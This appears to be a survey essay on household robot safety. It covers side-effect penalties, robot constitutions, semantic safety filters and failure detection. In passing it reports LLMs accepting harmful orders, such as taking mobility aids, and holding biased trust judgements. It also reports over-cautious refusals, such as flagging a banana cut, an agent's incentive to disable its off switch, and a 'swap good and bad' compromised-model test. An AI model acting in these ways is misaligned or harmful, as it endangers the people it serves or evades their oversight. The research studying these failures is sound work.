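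Researchers also disagree about whether to count improvements as change. Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility preservation counts gains too. Turner and colleagues have a good reason for including gains. A robot that disables its off switch keeps more options open, so a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage this. But suppose a pan that somebody else left on the hob is about to catch fire. Switching off the hob makes a huge difference compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on gains discourages the robot from preventing the fire. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that counting gains can get in the way of desirable changes.

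In tests, the stepwise comparison did best. Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of measure and comparison point in three grid worlds, small simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. Relative reachability and attainable utility both passed all three tests with stepwise inaction. Turner and colleagues used five grid worlds, including one with a crate that could get stuck in a corner and one with a person pacing back and forth. Their full method, which used stepwise inaction, passed all five tests, but it failed one when it used inaction from the start instead and two when it used the starting state.

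These successes needed help that a home robot wouldn't have. Turner and colleagues gave the full method a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test. Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for each world, using a score, hidden from the agent, that reflected what the designer really wanted. A manufacturer can't do this for side effects it hasn't thought of. Relative reachability also scales badly because it compares every state with every other, and a room with 30 objects that could each be in 10 places has 10³⁰ arrangements. Attainable utility preservation needs to evaluate only a few extra goals, so it should cope better with real rooms.

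### Treating the written objective as evidence

Because designers can make mistakes when they write objectives, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written objective as evidence about what the designer wanted, and take into account the conditions under which the designer wrote it.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer, Alice, who expects her robot to meet grass and dirt paths. She writes an objective that rewards reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava. Alice's objective has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into it. A robot using inverse reward design considers that Alice tested her objective where there was no lava. An objective with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so she could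 equally have meant that one.

The method applies Bayes' rule, which updates a belief in the light of evidence:

P(true objective | written objective, training world) ∝ P(written objective | true objective, training world) × P(true objective)

The first factor on the right is large if the written objective leads to behaviour in the training world that scores well on the supposed true objective. It is proportional to exp(β × that score), where β now stands for how good the designer is at writing objectives. The robot draws a sample of plausible true objectives from the resulting distribution and chooses the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest.

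A robot trained in homes with no jigsaws on the floor has no evidence about whether driving over one is worth −50, 0 or +5 points. If it plans for the worst, it assumes −50 and will accept any detour that loses fewer than 50 points.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in grid worlds in which lava covered 5% of the map. Robots that took the objective literally often entered it, while robots using inverse reward design reliably avoided it when they had a separate signal for each type of terrain. In a harder version, the robot had no signal for lava, only 50 raw sensor readings, and the method still helped. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted the ground into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target. A home robot could fail in the same way. If its vision system has to choose from a fixed list of objects, it may label the jigsaw a rug,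 and the planner will then not treat the jigsaw with caution.

Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as the paper's example of a giant pot of gold or, at home, a new ramp that would save the robot from a step. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that the method assumes the written objective was right for the training world. If the training homes were full of vases and the designer forgot to penalise breaking them, the robot will infer that the designer didn't mind. Designers can reduce the chance of such mistakes by writing a separate objective for each of several environments and letting the robot combine them, as *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes.

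### Learning from how people left the room

The vase is fragile, and people have walked past it for months without breaking it, which is some evidence that they want it intact. Shah and colleagues reason that people have already arranged their home largely the way they want it, so a robot can learn what they care about from the state in which it finds the home. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of an untrodden carpet beside a paved path. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

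The algorithm simulates the past. For each possible set of preferences θ, it works out how likely it is that a person with those preferences would have left the room in its present state s₀. It adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there, then picks the preferences that make the room least surprising:

θ* = argmax ln p(s₀ | θ), where p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ)

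The robot then acts on a weighted sum of these preferences and its stated task.

Shah and colleagues tried this in five small hand-built environments. The robot avoided the vase and the toy train without being told to. In another case, the train would stop without a fresh battery. Because one battery was missing and the train was running, the robot inferred that its owner wanted the train to keep going, so it put a new battery in. Penalties based on relative reachability or on any departure from the starting state discouraged this by treating it as one more side effect.

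The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the owner would have taken. An owner who never walked that way would have left the vase intact whether or not they cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from the intact vase and broke it. Oddly, the robot did better when it didn't know where the owner had started, because it then considered more routes, including some that passed the vase.

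Inferred preferences can also conflict with the task. "Tidy the living room" is a request to change the room, but the method tends to favour leaving things as they are. Somebody left both the sock on the floor and the half-finished jigsaw on the table, and a single look at the room may not be enough to tell that only the sock should be moved, to the laundry. Shah and colleagues also question whether a robot should carry out tasks that it has only inferred. In one test, a robot with no stated task saw two apples in a basket and started picking apples.

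Watching people or hearing from them gives stronger evidence. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) has a language model infer a household preference from what people do, then passes that preference to a planner along with the instruction. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot learns a side-effect penalty from people's approvals, corrections and demonstrations. Breaking a vase on carpet counts as mild and loses the robot 5 points, while breaking one on a hard floor counts as severe and loses it 10. If the robot also loses 1 point a second, it should make a seven-second detour to avoid breaking a vase on a hard floor, but not one on carpet. The feedback has to include severity, because a plain "no" makes the robot treat every bad action as severe. A classifier then predicts the penalty in situations that nobody has commented on.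 Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated settings and assumed that people always answer accurately and at once.

A small user study in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) came closer to a real home. Twelve people corrected a robot arm's behaviour in their own words, watching it in simulation because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, and their method learned what the users wanted.

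### Harm that happens only if the robot fails

All these methods are based on the results that the robot expects from its actions. A robot that carries hot tea over a baby's head expects to arrive with the tea still in the mug. If the plan works, the baby is unharmed and nothing has changed, so a side-effect penalty that assumes success is zero, even though the gripper could slip and spill the tea on the baby.

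*Failing Gracefully*, by Nguyen and colleagues, puts that danger into the objective. The planner looks for the path x₁, …, x_T that minimises:

Σₜ [ V(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) + w · Σⱼ Σᵢ Pₜ(xₜ, eᵢ, rⱼ | failure) · S(eᵢ, rⱼ) ]

V is the cost of moving from one position to the next. The rⱼ are the parts of the robot that could do harm: its body, the object it carries and the contents of that object. The body is included because a robot can hurt someone even when it carries nothing, as when a humanoid that was getting up struck a man. The eᵢ are the people, pets and things nearby. P is the probability that a failure at that moment would harm eᵢ, S is how severe the harm would be, and w weights the harm against the extra movement.

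Suppose the direct route to the sofa has a movement penalty of 5 and passes close to a person. If the robot dropped the mug there, the chance of hitting the person would be 0.4 and the severity 10, so the harm term is 4. A detour has a movement penalty of 6 but reduces the chance to 0.05, so its harm term is 0.5. The total penalty is then 5 + 4w for the direct route and 6 + 0.5w for the detour. The detour's total is lower when 3.5w is greater than 1, or when w is greater than about 0.29.

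P is the probability given that a failure has already happened, and the formula doesn't include the chance of the failure itself. A robot that drops one mug in 100 will therefore take the same route as one that drops one in 10,000, unless somebody gives them different values of w.

The researchers tested the formula in FailBench, the paper's simulator, which can make a joint go limp or stick, add noise to a sensor, weaken the grip or cut the power. But the published test used only dropped objects. A simulated arm carried an object across a table along four different paths, passing over items with a severity of 10 or 2. They ran each path 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop in each run, so each path had about 15 drops.

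| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total cost with w = 1 | Average harm observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

*Failing Gracefully* reports that the observed harm generally agrees with the predictions. That is true of paths 3 and 4, but path 2, which had the lowest total cost, did the most harm. A planner using this objective would have chosen it. Raising w only from 1 to 1.2 would have changed the choice to path 3, which did about a fourteenth of the harm. Path 1 is more worrying, because the formula rated it slightly safer than path 3 and it did eight times as much harm. With so few drops, some of this may be chance, but the prediction is also crude. It measures how much the carried object overlaps with whatever lies below it, as seen from above,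 so it doesn't account for an object that bounces or rolls.

The formula also requires information about what every object is and how easily it breaks. It can't assign the right severity to a visitor's oxygen machine if nobody has told the robot what the machine is for. The researchers suggest that models trained on images and text could estimate severity from the camera feed, but they haven't tested this.

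### What has reached robot arms and foundation models

There appears to be no published test of relative reachability or attainable utility preservation on a physical household robot. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), from November, still relies on papers from 2017 to 2020 to describe research on side effects. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts a penalty for actions that are hard to reverse, but its agent stores its estimates in a table with an entry for every state and action, which would be unworkable for a living room. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation for language-model agents that write code or play text games.

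The closest work on robots penalises damage instead of change. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give every object in a simulated home a health score that starts at 100. Excessive force, heat, cold or liquid lowers it. During training, the robot earns its task reward minus a weight times the damage it causes:

r = R_task − w · (d_mechanical + d_thermal + d_fluid)

In simulation, the penalty raised the share of runs in which the robot finished the task without damage from 13% to 33% for putting a cereal box on a shelf, and from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water. For a robot that learned to place a plate from scratch, the share rose from almost 0% to over 80%. With ordinary training, GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of runs but did so without damage in only 4%.

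Balaji and colleagues also ran a test on a physical arm, although it didn't use the penalty. They trained two policies by imitation. The first learned from all the demonstrations that people had recorded without seeing the health scores. The second learned from a larger set, after the researchers had removed every demonstration in which an object lost more than 5 points of health. In 20 trials each, the first policy behaved unsafely 75% of the time, for example by spilling water on a laptop, and the second did so 15% of the time. Both finished the task about equally often. This is encouraging because most current robot policies learn by imitation and have no reward to subtract a penalty from. But the test covered only two tasks, and the arm received the objects' positions directly instead of finding them with a camera.

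Training a penalty into a large robot model can make it worse at harmless chores. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) trained one to avoid actions that could injure people. This strongly suppressed unsafe actions, but average success on one set of ordinary simulated tasks fell from 73.7% to 63.5%. On another set, average success rose from 46.9% to 49.0%, even though the robot grasped objects less reliably. The training also targets known ways of injuring people, so it isn't a general defence against side effects.

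OopsieVerse has a similar gap because people still have to set each object's limits by hand, including how much force it can take and how hot it can get. Balaji and colleagues expect language and vision models to take over much of this work. Even with perfect limits, though, a damage score misses some things that matter in a home. A robot that sweeps a half-finished jigsaw into its box undoes someone's work without damaging the pieces. The quickest way to prevent this may be to tell the robot, in words, to leave unfinished projects alone.

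## Adding safety rules that depend on context and history

A speed limit applies to everything a robot does, but a rule such as "keep metal out of the microwave" depends on both the object and its location. A metal cup is harmless on a shelf, for example. Robots that plan with language models can take such rules in plain words, but it is harder to make a robot apply the right rule to the current scene and keep applying it after the scene changes.

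The newest models still make such mistakes. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows Claude Opus 5.5 dropping a phone into water while controlling a robot, and GPT-6 Astra carrying a cup of milk over a power strip. If asked, either model could probably explain why its action was a bad idea.

### Robot constitutions

Google DeepMind's work on written rules began with *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), a system for collecting training data in offices. It ran more than 20 robots at a time across four buildings, with each person supervising three to five. A language model proposed tasks for the robot based on a description of each scene. To keep the proposals safe, the researchers put a list of written rules, called a "robot constitution", into the model's prompt. Some rules adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which begin with a ban on harming humans. Others discouraged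 tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment, or described the robot's limits, such as having only one arm. The model then checked each proposal against the same rules.

The researchers tested this in five scenes with lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. Without the constitution, 9 of 50 proposed tasks (18%) were safe and feasible. When the model used it both to propose tasks and to check them, 25 of the 30 tasks that passed the check (83%) were safe and feasible. The check did less well in a sample of 64 scenes from the robots' normal work. Of 259 proposals, 31 were unsuitable, and the check let through 14 of these, which human operators had to reject.

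A home robot that avoids everything sharp, fragile or electrical can't load a dishwasher. It needs more specific rules, and far more than anyone would want to write by hand. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates rules from pictures. The method starts with an ordinary photo from a robot's or a person's camera. A model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator draws it. The model then generates several contexts for the new picture, writes good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules against the bad ones. A picture with a chainsaw on the table led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The contexts matter because picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler.

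To assemble a constitution, the researchers' program goes through the rules and skips any that repeat or conflict with earlier ones. It can also amend rules by repeatedly using a model to generate a situation in which a rule gives a bad result and rewrite the rule to cover it. For example, a rule against ever injuring people would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

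The same project produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Some questions use the generated pictures, and others are based on reports of injuries treated at about 100 US hospitals. One of the injury questions describes a 68-year-old woman who wants to reach a high shelf and is told to stand on the edge of a chair. A model's score is how often it agrees with human judges. The generated constitutions drew only on pictures, yet the best of them raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the injury questions from 89.7% to 94.7%, so the rules seem to apply beyond the scenes they were generated from.

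The top score Sermanet and colleagues report for the whole benchmark, 84.3%, is an average of two conditions. In one, the model answers normally. In the other, which imitates a compromised model, it is prompted to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution, if it has one.

| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal | Told to swap good and bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
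| Short rules based on what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Under normal conditions, the 128 rules add only about four points, and a much shorter text does slightly better. The long constitution helps mainly when the model's own judgement has gone wrong. It is also about 298,000 characters long, the length of a short novel, which is a lot for a robot to process before a simple action such as picking up a cup.

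### Recognising danger and acting on it

The next version of the benchmark tested skills closer to a robot's work. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging how an action would change the risk, with a best score of 74%. Recognising risks was also harder from video than from text, with a gap in accuracy of 27% for Claude and 40% for GPT-5.

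The models did worst on questions about the robot's own body. The researchers gave each model a picture and a limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and asked it to point to suitable objects. Between 38.6% and 75% of the answers broke the limit, depending on the model. The best models went wrong most often on the shape and type of the gripper, plausibly because the internet has much more text about hot stoves than about which jug a particular clamp can hold.

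Those scores date from September 2025, and newer models have replaced all three. Google DeepMind added a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic when it released its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says the benchmark measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe calls to the model that moves the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which describes the new planning model, reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring people nearby. It also tells users not to rely on the models where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property, which seems to include carrying hot tea past a baby.

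Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from noticing a hazard in a harmless one. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models control of a pair of robot arms and four unsafe instructions. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. Yet those two models carried milk over a power strip and dropped a phone into water, in tasks that did not call for violence.

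### Turning a rule into a limit on movement

A semantic safety filter turns the meaning of a scene into limits on motion that the safety layer can enforce. Without those limits, a robot could correctly answer a question about milk and electricity and still move its arm unsafely.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built one for a robot arm. The system first maps the scene from 50 to 200 images and labels the objects. It then asks a language model about the object in the gripper and each object nearby. May a cup of water pass above a laptop? Should the arm slow down near it? May the cup tilt? If water must not pass above the laptop, the software marks the space over the laptop as forbidden. At every moment, the filter picks the permitted movement closest to the one that the operator or policy requested:

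minimise ‖u − u_cmd‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here u_cmd is the requested movement and u is the movement the filter allows. h is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, and α determines how fast the robot may approach that edge. The full version also penalises tilting when the cup must stay upright. If the arm holds a dry sponge instead, it may pass over the laptop. In a real kitchen, the filter stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove.

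When a person steered the arm while it held a cup of water near some books, the arm broke a rule 70% of the time without a filter, 65% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions, and never with the semantic filter. But the language model had produced these rules, so the result shows only that the filter enforces rules well. Brunke and colleagues checked separately whether the rules were right by comparing them with more than 50 known constraints. The model found 99% of the constraints, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were needed. The researchers also assumed in their experiments that nothing in the scene moved unless the robot moved it, so the results don't cover a cat walking through it.

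*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that writes safety rules for mobile robots as they operate. A vision-language model uses images from the robot's camera to produce short statements such as AROUND(wet_floor_sign), which means that the area around the sign is unsafe. A second model outlines the sign in the image, and CORE uses depth readings to place the forbidden area on a map of the floor. In CORE, h is the distance to the boundary of that area in metres, and α(h) is 0.25h. A robot may therefore approach the boundary at up to 0.5 metres per second from 2 metres away and up to 0.1 metres per second from 40 centimetres away, and it has to stop at the boundary.

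The researchers tested CORE in 30 laboratory trials with Spot, a four-legged robot. The robot's normal controller steered it towards somewhere unsafe in half the trials and along a safe route in the rest. CORE acted correctly in 26 trials, with two failures in each half. A filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none of the unsafe movements. In one of CORE's failures, the model wrote an overly cautious rule that blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system misidentified something or put the boundary in the wrong place. CORE enforced every correct boundary, so a better motion controller would not have prevented any of these failures.

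The vision-language model is also slow. It takes about four seconds to interpret an image, and a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 2 metres in that time. In some simulated runs, the model missed a hazard at first and recognised it only after the robot had gone too far. Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate a guarantee that 90% of journeys will be safe, provided their estimate of how often the model detects hazards is right. A household robot that makes 20 trips a day could meet that standard and still enter an unsafe area twice a day.

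### The lamp cord and the pitcher

Both filters describe danger mainly as places where the robot shouldn't go. In Tsai and colleagues' example, a lamp's cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher, and the robot can break the pitcher without entering any of those places.

Suppose the cord has 20 centimetres of slack between the lamp and the pitcher's handle, and the robot has to move the lamp 50 centimetres to the left, away from the pitcher. Its arm starts 40 centimetres from the glass and only gets farther away, so the robot always obeys a rule to stay at least 10 centimetres from glass. But the cord goes tight after 20 centimetres and drags the pitcher off the table over the next 30. A useful rule would keep the lamp within 20 centimetres of its starting position until somebody frees the cord.

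Tsai and colleagues distinguish several ways the robot can fail. It may not see that the cord is caught. It may see the cord but fail to predict the pull, or predict the pull but fail to turn that prediction into a limit on its movement. Better cameras would help only with the first failure.

Current filters would probably not handle the cord well. The language model in Brunke and colleagues' system works from object labels and a general description of the scene, and the labels "lamp" and "pitcher" don't show that the cord is tangled. CORE's published version has four spatial terms (on, near, around and between), none of which means "tied to", though developers could add one. If a second look doesn't show where the cord runs, Tsai and colleagues want the robot to act in a way that is safe whether or not the cord is caught, or leave the lamp alone.

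### Keeping the right rule in force

Tsai and colleagues use "protection validity" to mean that the limits a robot is enforcing still match the safety requirement, given the present scene and what happened earlier. A companion idea, protection viability, means that the robot still has a way to obey those limits. Validity requires the robot to read the scene correctly, and it also requires three things of the robot's designers.

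Household robots have to keep safety requirements separate from task requests. A vision-language-action model normally receives a single instruction. If the robot's maker puts "never enter the study" at the start of that instruction, the model processes it as ordinary text, with no guaranteed priority over what a user says next. Tsai and colleagues propose a separate input that records what the robot must protect, who set the requirement and how far it extends. A check outside the model would review any change to this input. The researchers haven't built this system, and they leave open whether the model would still keep requirements and requests separate after further training, in long conversations or when instructions conflict.

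Designers also have to decide who may change a requirement. If a guest sends the robot into a room the owner has closed to it, Tsai and colleagues would have the robot treat this as a request it can refuse, not as a change to the rule. Similarly, the robot can learn about a hazard from a warning label without treating the label as policy. No general safety test can settle these questions for a particular home. *ARC* (2026) makes this point about ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model's behaviour but doesn't establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

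A six-year-old should be able to stop the robot, but not to make it open the knife drawer. One reasonable policy is to let anyone add a restriction but let only a few people remove one. The right to add restrictions still needs limits, because a visitor who bans the robot from the kitchen might stop it from bringing the owner their medicine. The owner's authority has limits too, since carrying hot tea over a baby is dangerous no matter who orders it.

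The third requirement is to lift a restriction only on evidence. If somebody interrupts the robot while it is rinsing paint out of a cloth, the restriction on using the cloth should last until the robot has checked that that same cloth is clean, or until someone with the authority lifts it. A record that the robot began rinsing isn't enough, and neither is a clean cloth of the same colour nearby. Tsai and colleagues point to partial solutions. Safety Chip tracks rules across a sequence of actions, but assumes that its information about the world is correct. SafeMem keeps track of objects after they leave the camera's view, and its developers have tested it on a physical robot arm.

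This approach could make a robot steadily less useful. If the robot can't tell whether cloths are clean, it may eventually refuse to touch a whole drawer of them. Asking the owner would often be the easiest way to find out which ones it can use.

### Rules that treat people differently

To know whose orders to follow, a robot has to tell people apart, and a model may do that using prejudices nobody would write into a rule. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, gave language models prompts based on tasks a robot might do around people. Models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". They also accepted harmful instructions, including orders to take away people's mobility aids.

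Physical safety rules can miss harms such as taking away a mobility aid. A robot could slowly roll a wheelchair out of the room without touching anyone or damaging anything, and leave the wheelchair's owner stranded. Neither a collision filter nor a damage penalty would prevent this.

The models in that study are several generations old, and newer ones may well refuse such an order. But a refusal test doesn't measure whether a robot hands scissors to one visitor and withholds them from another because of the visitors' appearance. To measure that, testers would have to repeat the same request in the same room and change only the person. The usual way of building benchmarks may also hide the problem. Jindal and colleagues removed questions on which their human judges disagreed too much, which makes the scores more reliable but could discard cases that disabled and non-disabled people see differently.

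A robot should treat people differently when their safety requires it, for example by giving more room to a visitor with a cane and keeping hot drinks away from a crawling baby. Such rules are easiest to defend when they depend on the physical fact that creates the danger, such as a cane in the robot's path or a child within reach of a hot drink. A person's disability is not evidence of whether they are honest or entitled to give the robot orders.

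### Written rules or learned judgement?

Sermanet and colleagues argue that developers should give the model written rules rather than rely on its judgement alone. Models differ in what they have learned, and the small, fast ones that suit robots may lack safety knowledge, so a shared text gives them all the same standard. People can read the text, edit it for their own home and see which rule led to a refusal. The results in the "swap good and bad" condition support this argument, because specific rules still work when the model's own values can't be trusted.

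But rules are also sometimes misapplied. In a live demonstration, a Gemini model checking instructions against a constitution flagged cutting a banana because it classed the banana as a fragile item, and cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues don't count the egg as an error, since people disagree about it, and they accept that interpreting a constitution takes common sense.

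CORE provides the best evidence for writing safety rules after seeing the surroundings. In simulation, it handled 93.3% of the unsafe tasks correctly. A version whose language model had to write the rules beforehand handled only 16.6% correctly, because general advice such as avoiding hazard signs covered only the obvious cases.

However, CORE turns each judgement into an explicit limit, which a separate filter enforces. This seems the right division of work for a home. People write down the few outcomes that the robot must always prevent, the model works out what preventing them requires in a particular room, and a filter that the model can't overrule enforces the result. The model should be free to add restrictions, but not to lift one that a person has set. The robot will sometimes refuse to cut a banana, which is annoying but easy for the owner to correct. It is much harder to correct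 the error if the model misses the cord on the lamp and classifies the table as safe with high confidence.

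## Recognising that a situation is unfamiliar

A robot that wrongly classifies a table as safe has no reason to look again, ask for help or stop. It needs a measure of how reliable its perception and plans are. Engineers usually reduce this to a single score that rises when something seems wrong, and the robot raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. They have to decide what the score should measure and how high to set the threshold.

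### Noise in the world and gaps in knowledge

A robot can be uncertain because the world is unpredictable, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. For example, a sleeping dog may wake and jump to either side, and no amount of training would let the robot predict which. A robot can also be uncertain because it has learned too little, which is called epistemic uncertainty. If it has never met a portable oxygen machine, it doesn't know how to move one, although more training could teach it.

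A detector of unfamiliar situations should respond to gaps in the robot's knowledge and ignore random variation. If there are two equally good ways around a chair, a policy may sometimes go left and sometimes right even though the situation is familiar.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, separate the two with a standard formula for variance:

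Var(a | x, D) = E_θ[Var(a | x, θ)] + Var_θ[E(a | x, θ)]

Here a is the robot's action, x is the current input, D is the training data, and θ is one set of network weights that fits those data. The term E_θ[Var(a | x, θ)] measures noise as the variance within a single model, averaged over many models. The term Var_θ[E(a | x, θ)] measures the gap in knowledge as the variance between the models' average actions.

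Suppose three models each output a height for the gripper. For a familiar mug, all three average 10 centimetres, and each model's outputs have a variance of 4. The total variance is 4, and all of it is noise. For the oxygen machine, the models' averages are 4, 10 and 16 centimetres. The noise is still 4, but the variance between the averages is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24. This second part comes from a gap in knowledge, and it makes up most of the total variance of 28.

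### Disagreement between models

The formula suggests training several models separately and testing whether they agree. The models should choose similar actions where the training data determine the right one, but elsewhere each generalises differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a simple disagreement score, computed by generating several action sequences from the robot's policy and from each of the other models, then averaging the distances between them.

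Training and running several large models takes a lot of compute, so Lee and Har produce four altered copies of one model by making small random changes to some of its weights. They give all five models the same input and the same random starting noise. The score is the variance between the models' planned actions, averaged over the five most recent plans. The robot carries out only the original model's plan.

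The tests used 6,000 simulated runs in which objects had moved or changed appearance, or the surroundings had changed. One way to grade a failure detector is by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Disagreement between the altered models averaged 0.866, compared with 0.814 for repeatedly sampling actions from the original model, which mainly measures noise. The difference is modest, so a policy's noise seems to give some warning of failure too.

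Lee and Har also trained a physical robot arm to put a green cup in a box, then gave it a black cup. Over 50 runs, their method scored 0.862. A detector that measured only how unusual the input was did better, scoring 0.948.

### Distance from the training data

Random network distillation is a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Engineers train one network to copy the output of another, which has random, fixed weights, using data from successful runs. The copy is accurate for familiar inputs and poor for others, so a larger copying error indicates a less familiar input.

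Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared this with several other scores in a system called FAIL-Detect. Their own score uses a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into what looks like random noise centred on zero. The score is the squared distance from zero, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations. Neither method needs examples of failure, which is an advantage in a home, where nobody can collect an example of everything that might go wrong.

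But a robot can sometimes handle an unfamiliar situation well. In one of Xu and colleagues' physical tests, a robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey towels received a green one. In another, it had to fold a crumpled towel with a spatula lying nearby. When the researchers set the alarm threshold using only familiar conditions, most detectors raised far too many false alarms, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Setting a separate threshold for each condition worked better, but this requires successful runs in that condition, which a robot entering a new home doesn't have.

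*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in a simulated task where two robots close a box. The policy still succeeded 41% of the time with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, but three detectors that compared images with familiar ones flagged every success. A household robot meets something new almost every day, so a detector like this would often raise false alarms.

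### Changing plans and lack of progress

Agia and colleagues' system, Sentinel, checks whether a robot's consecutive plans agree. Many policies plan a batch of actions, execute part of it and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If a robot plans 16 actions and executes eight before replanning, the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. If these two sets of actions differ a lot, the robot is probably behaving erratically.

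A single pair of plans could differ only because there are two good routes. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time and measures the distance between the two sets. It adds up these distances over the run:

ηₜ = Σ D(old plans, new plans)

If ηₜ passes a threshold, the robot raises an alarm. In the box task with unfamiliar sizes, this check caught 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 7% of successes. But sampling is slow. With 256 samples, Xu and colleagues needed 1.45 seconds per check, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own score. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids the extra sampling by comparing plans the policy has already produced, and combines the result with a measure of distance from the training data.

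A robot can also fail while sticking to its plan. It may put a cup in the wrong place or push steadily against a stuck door. In tests dominated by such failures, Sentinel's consistency check caught only 44% of failures. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is still making progress, based on the task description, a video of the run so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. Together, the two checks caught 93%. When the model received a single image instead of the video, it flagged every run, including the successful ones.

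On a physical robot pushing a chair, the two checks together caught all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of ten successes. GPT-4o, one of the models the researchers used in 2024, took 14 seconds on average to respond. That may be fast enough to notice a stuck door, but the robot would need a much faster check to detect a cat under its wheels.

### Reading the policy's internal features

A movement policy turns its inputs into long lists of numbers, called features, before it chooses an action. *SAFE* (2025) reports that in failing runs these features drift into the same region, a "failure zone", even when the tasks differ. Its detector is a small network, trained on runs labelled as successes or failures, that computes a failure score from the features. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

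In simulation, one version of the detector scored 0.81 on tasks it was trained on and 0.78 on new ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best alternative scored 0.74 on the new tasks. These scores cover whole runs, so they include alarms that came after the robot had dropped something.

Several groups have extended this approach. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores individual moments. *VLA-Scope* (2026) also predicts, from the first image and the instruction, what kind of unfamiliar situation the robot is in. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds runs with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold.

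Rajaprakash and colleagues' changes improved failure detection on a physical arm, but the results were still disappointing. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of failures that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For one policy, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but flagging every run would have scored 0.73 because that policy failed often. For another policy, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for flagging every run.

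*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a detector meant to warn of a failure before it happens. It learns only from the part of each failed run that precedes the mistake, because later images would teach it to recognise a dropped bowl rather than a robot about to drop one. It also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp, which could help the robot choose a response.

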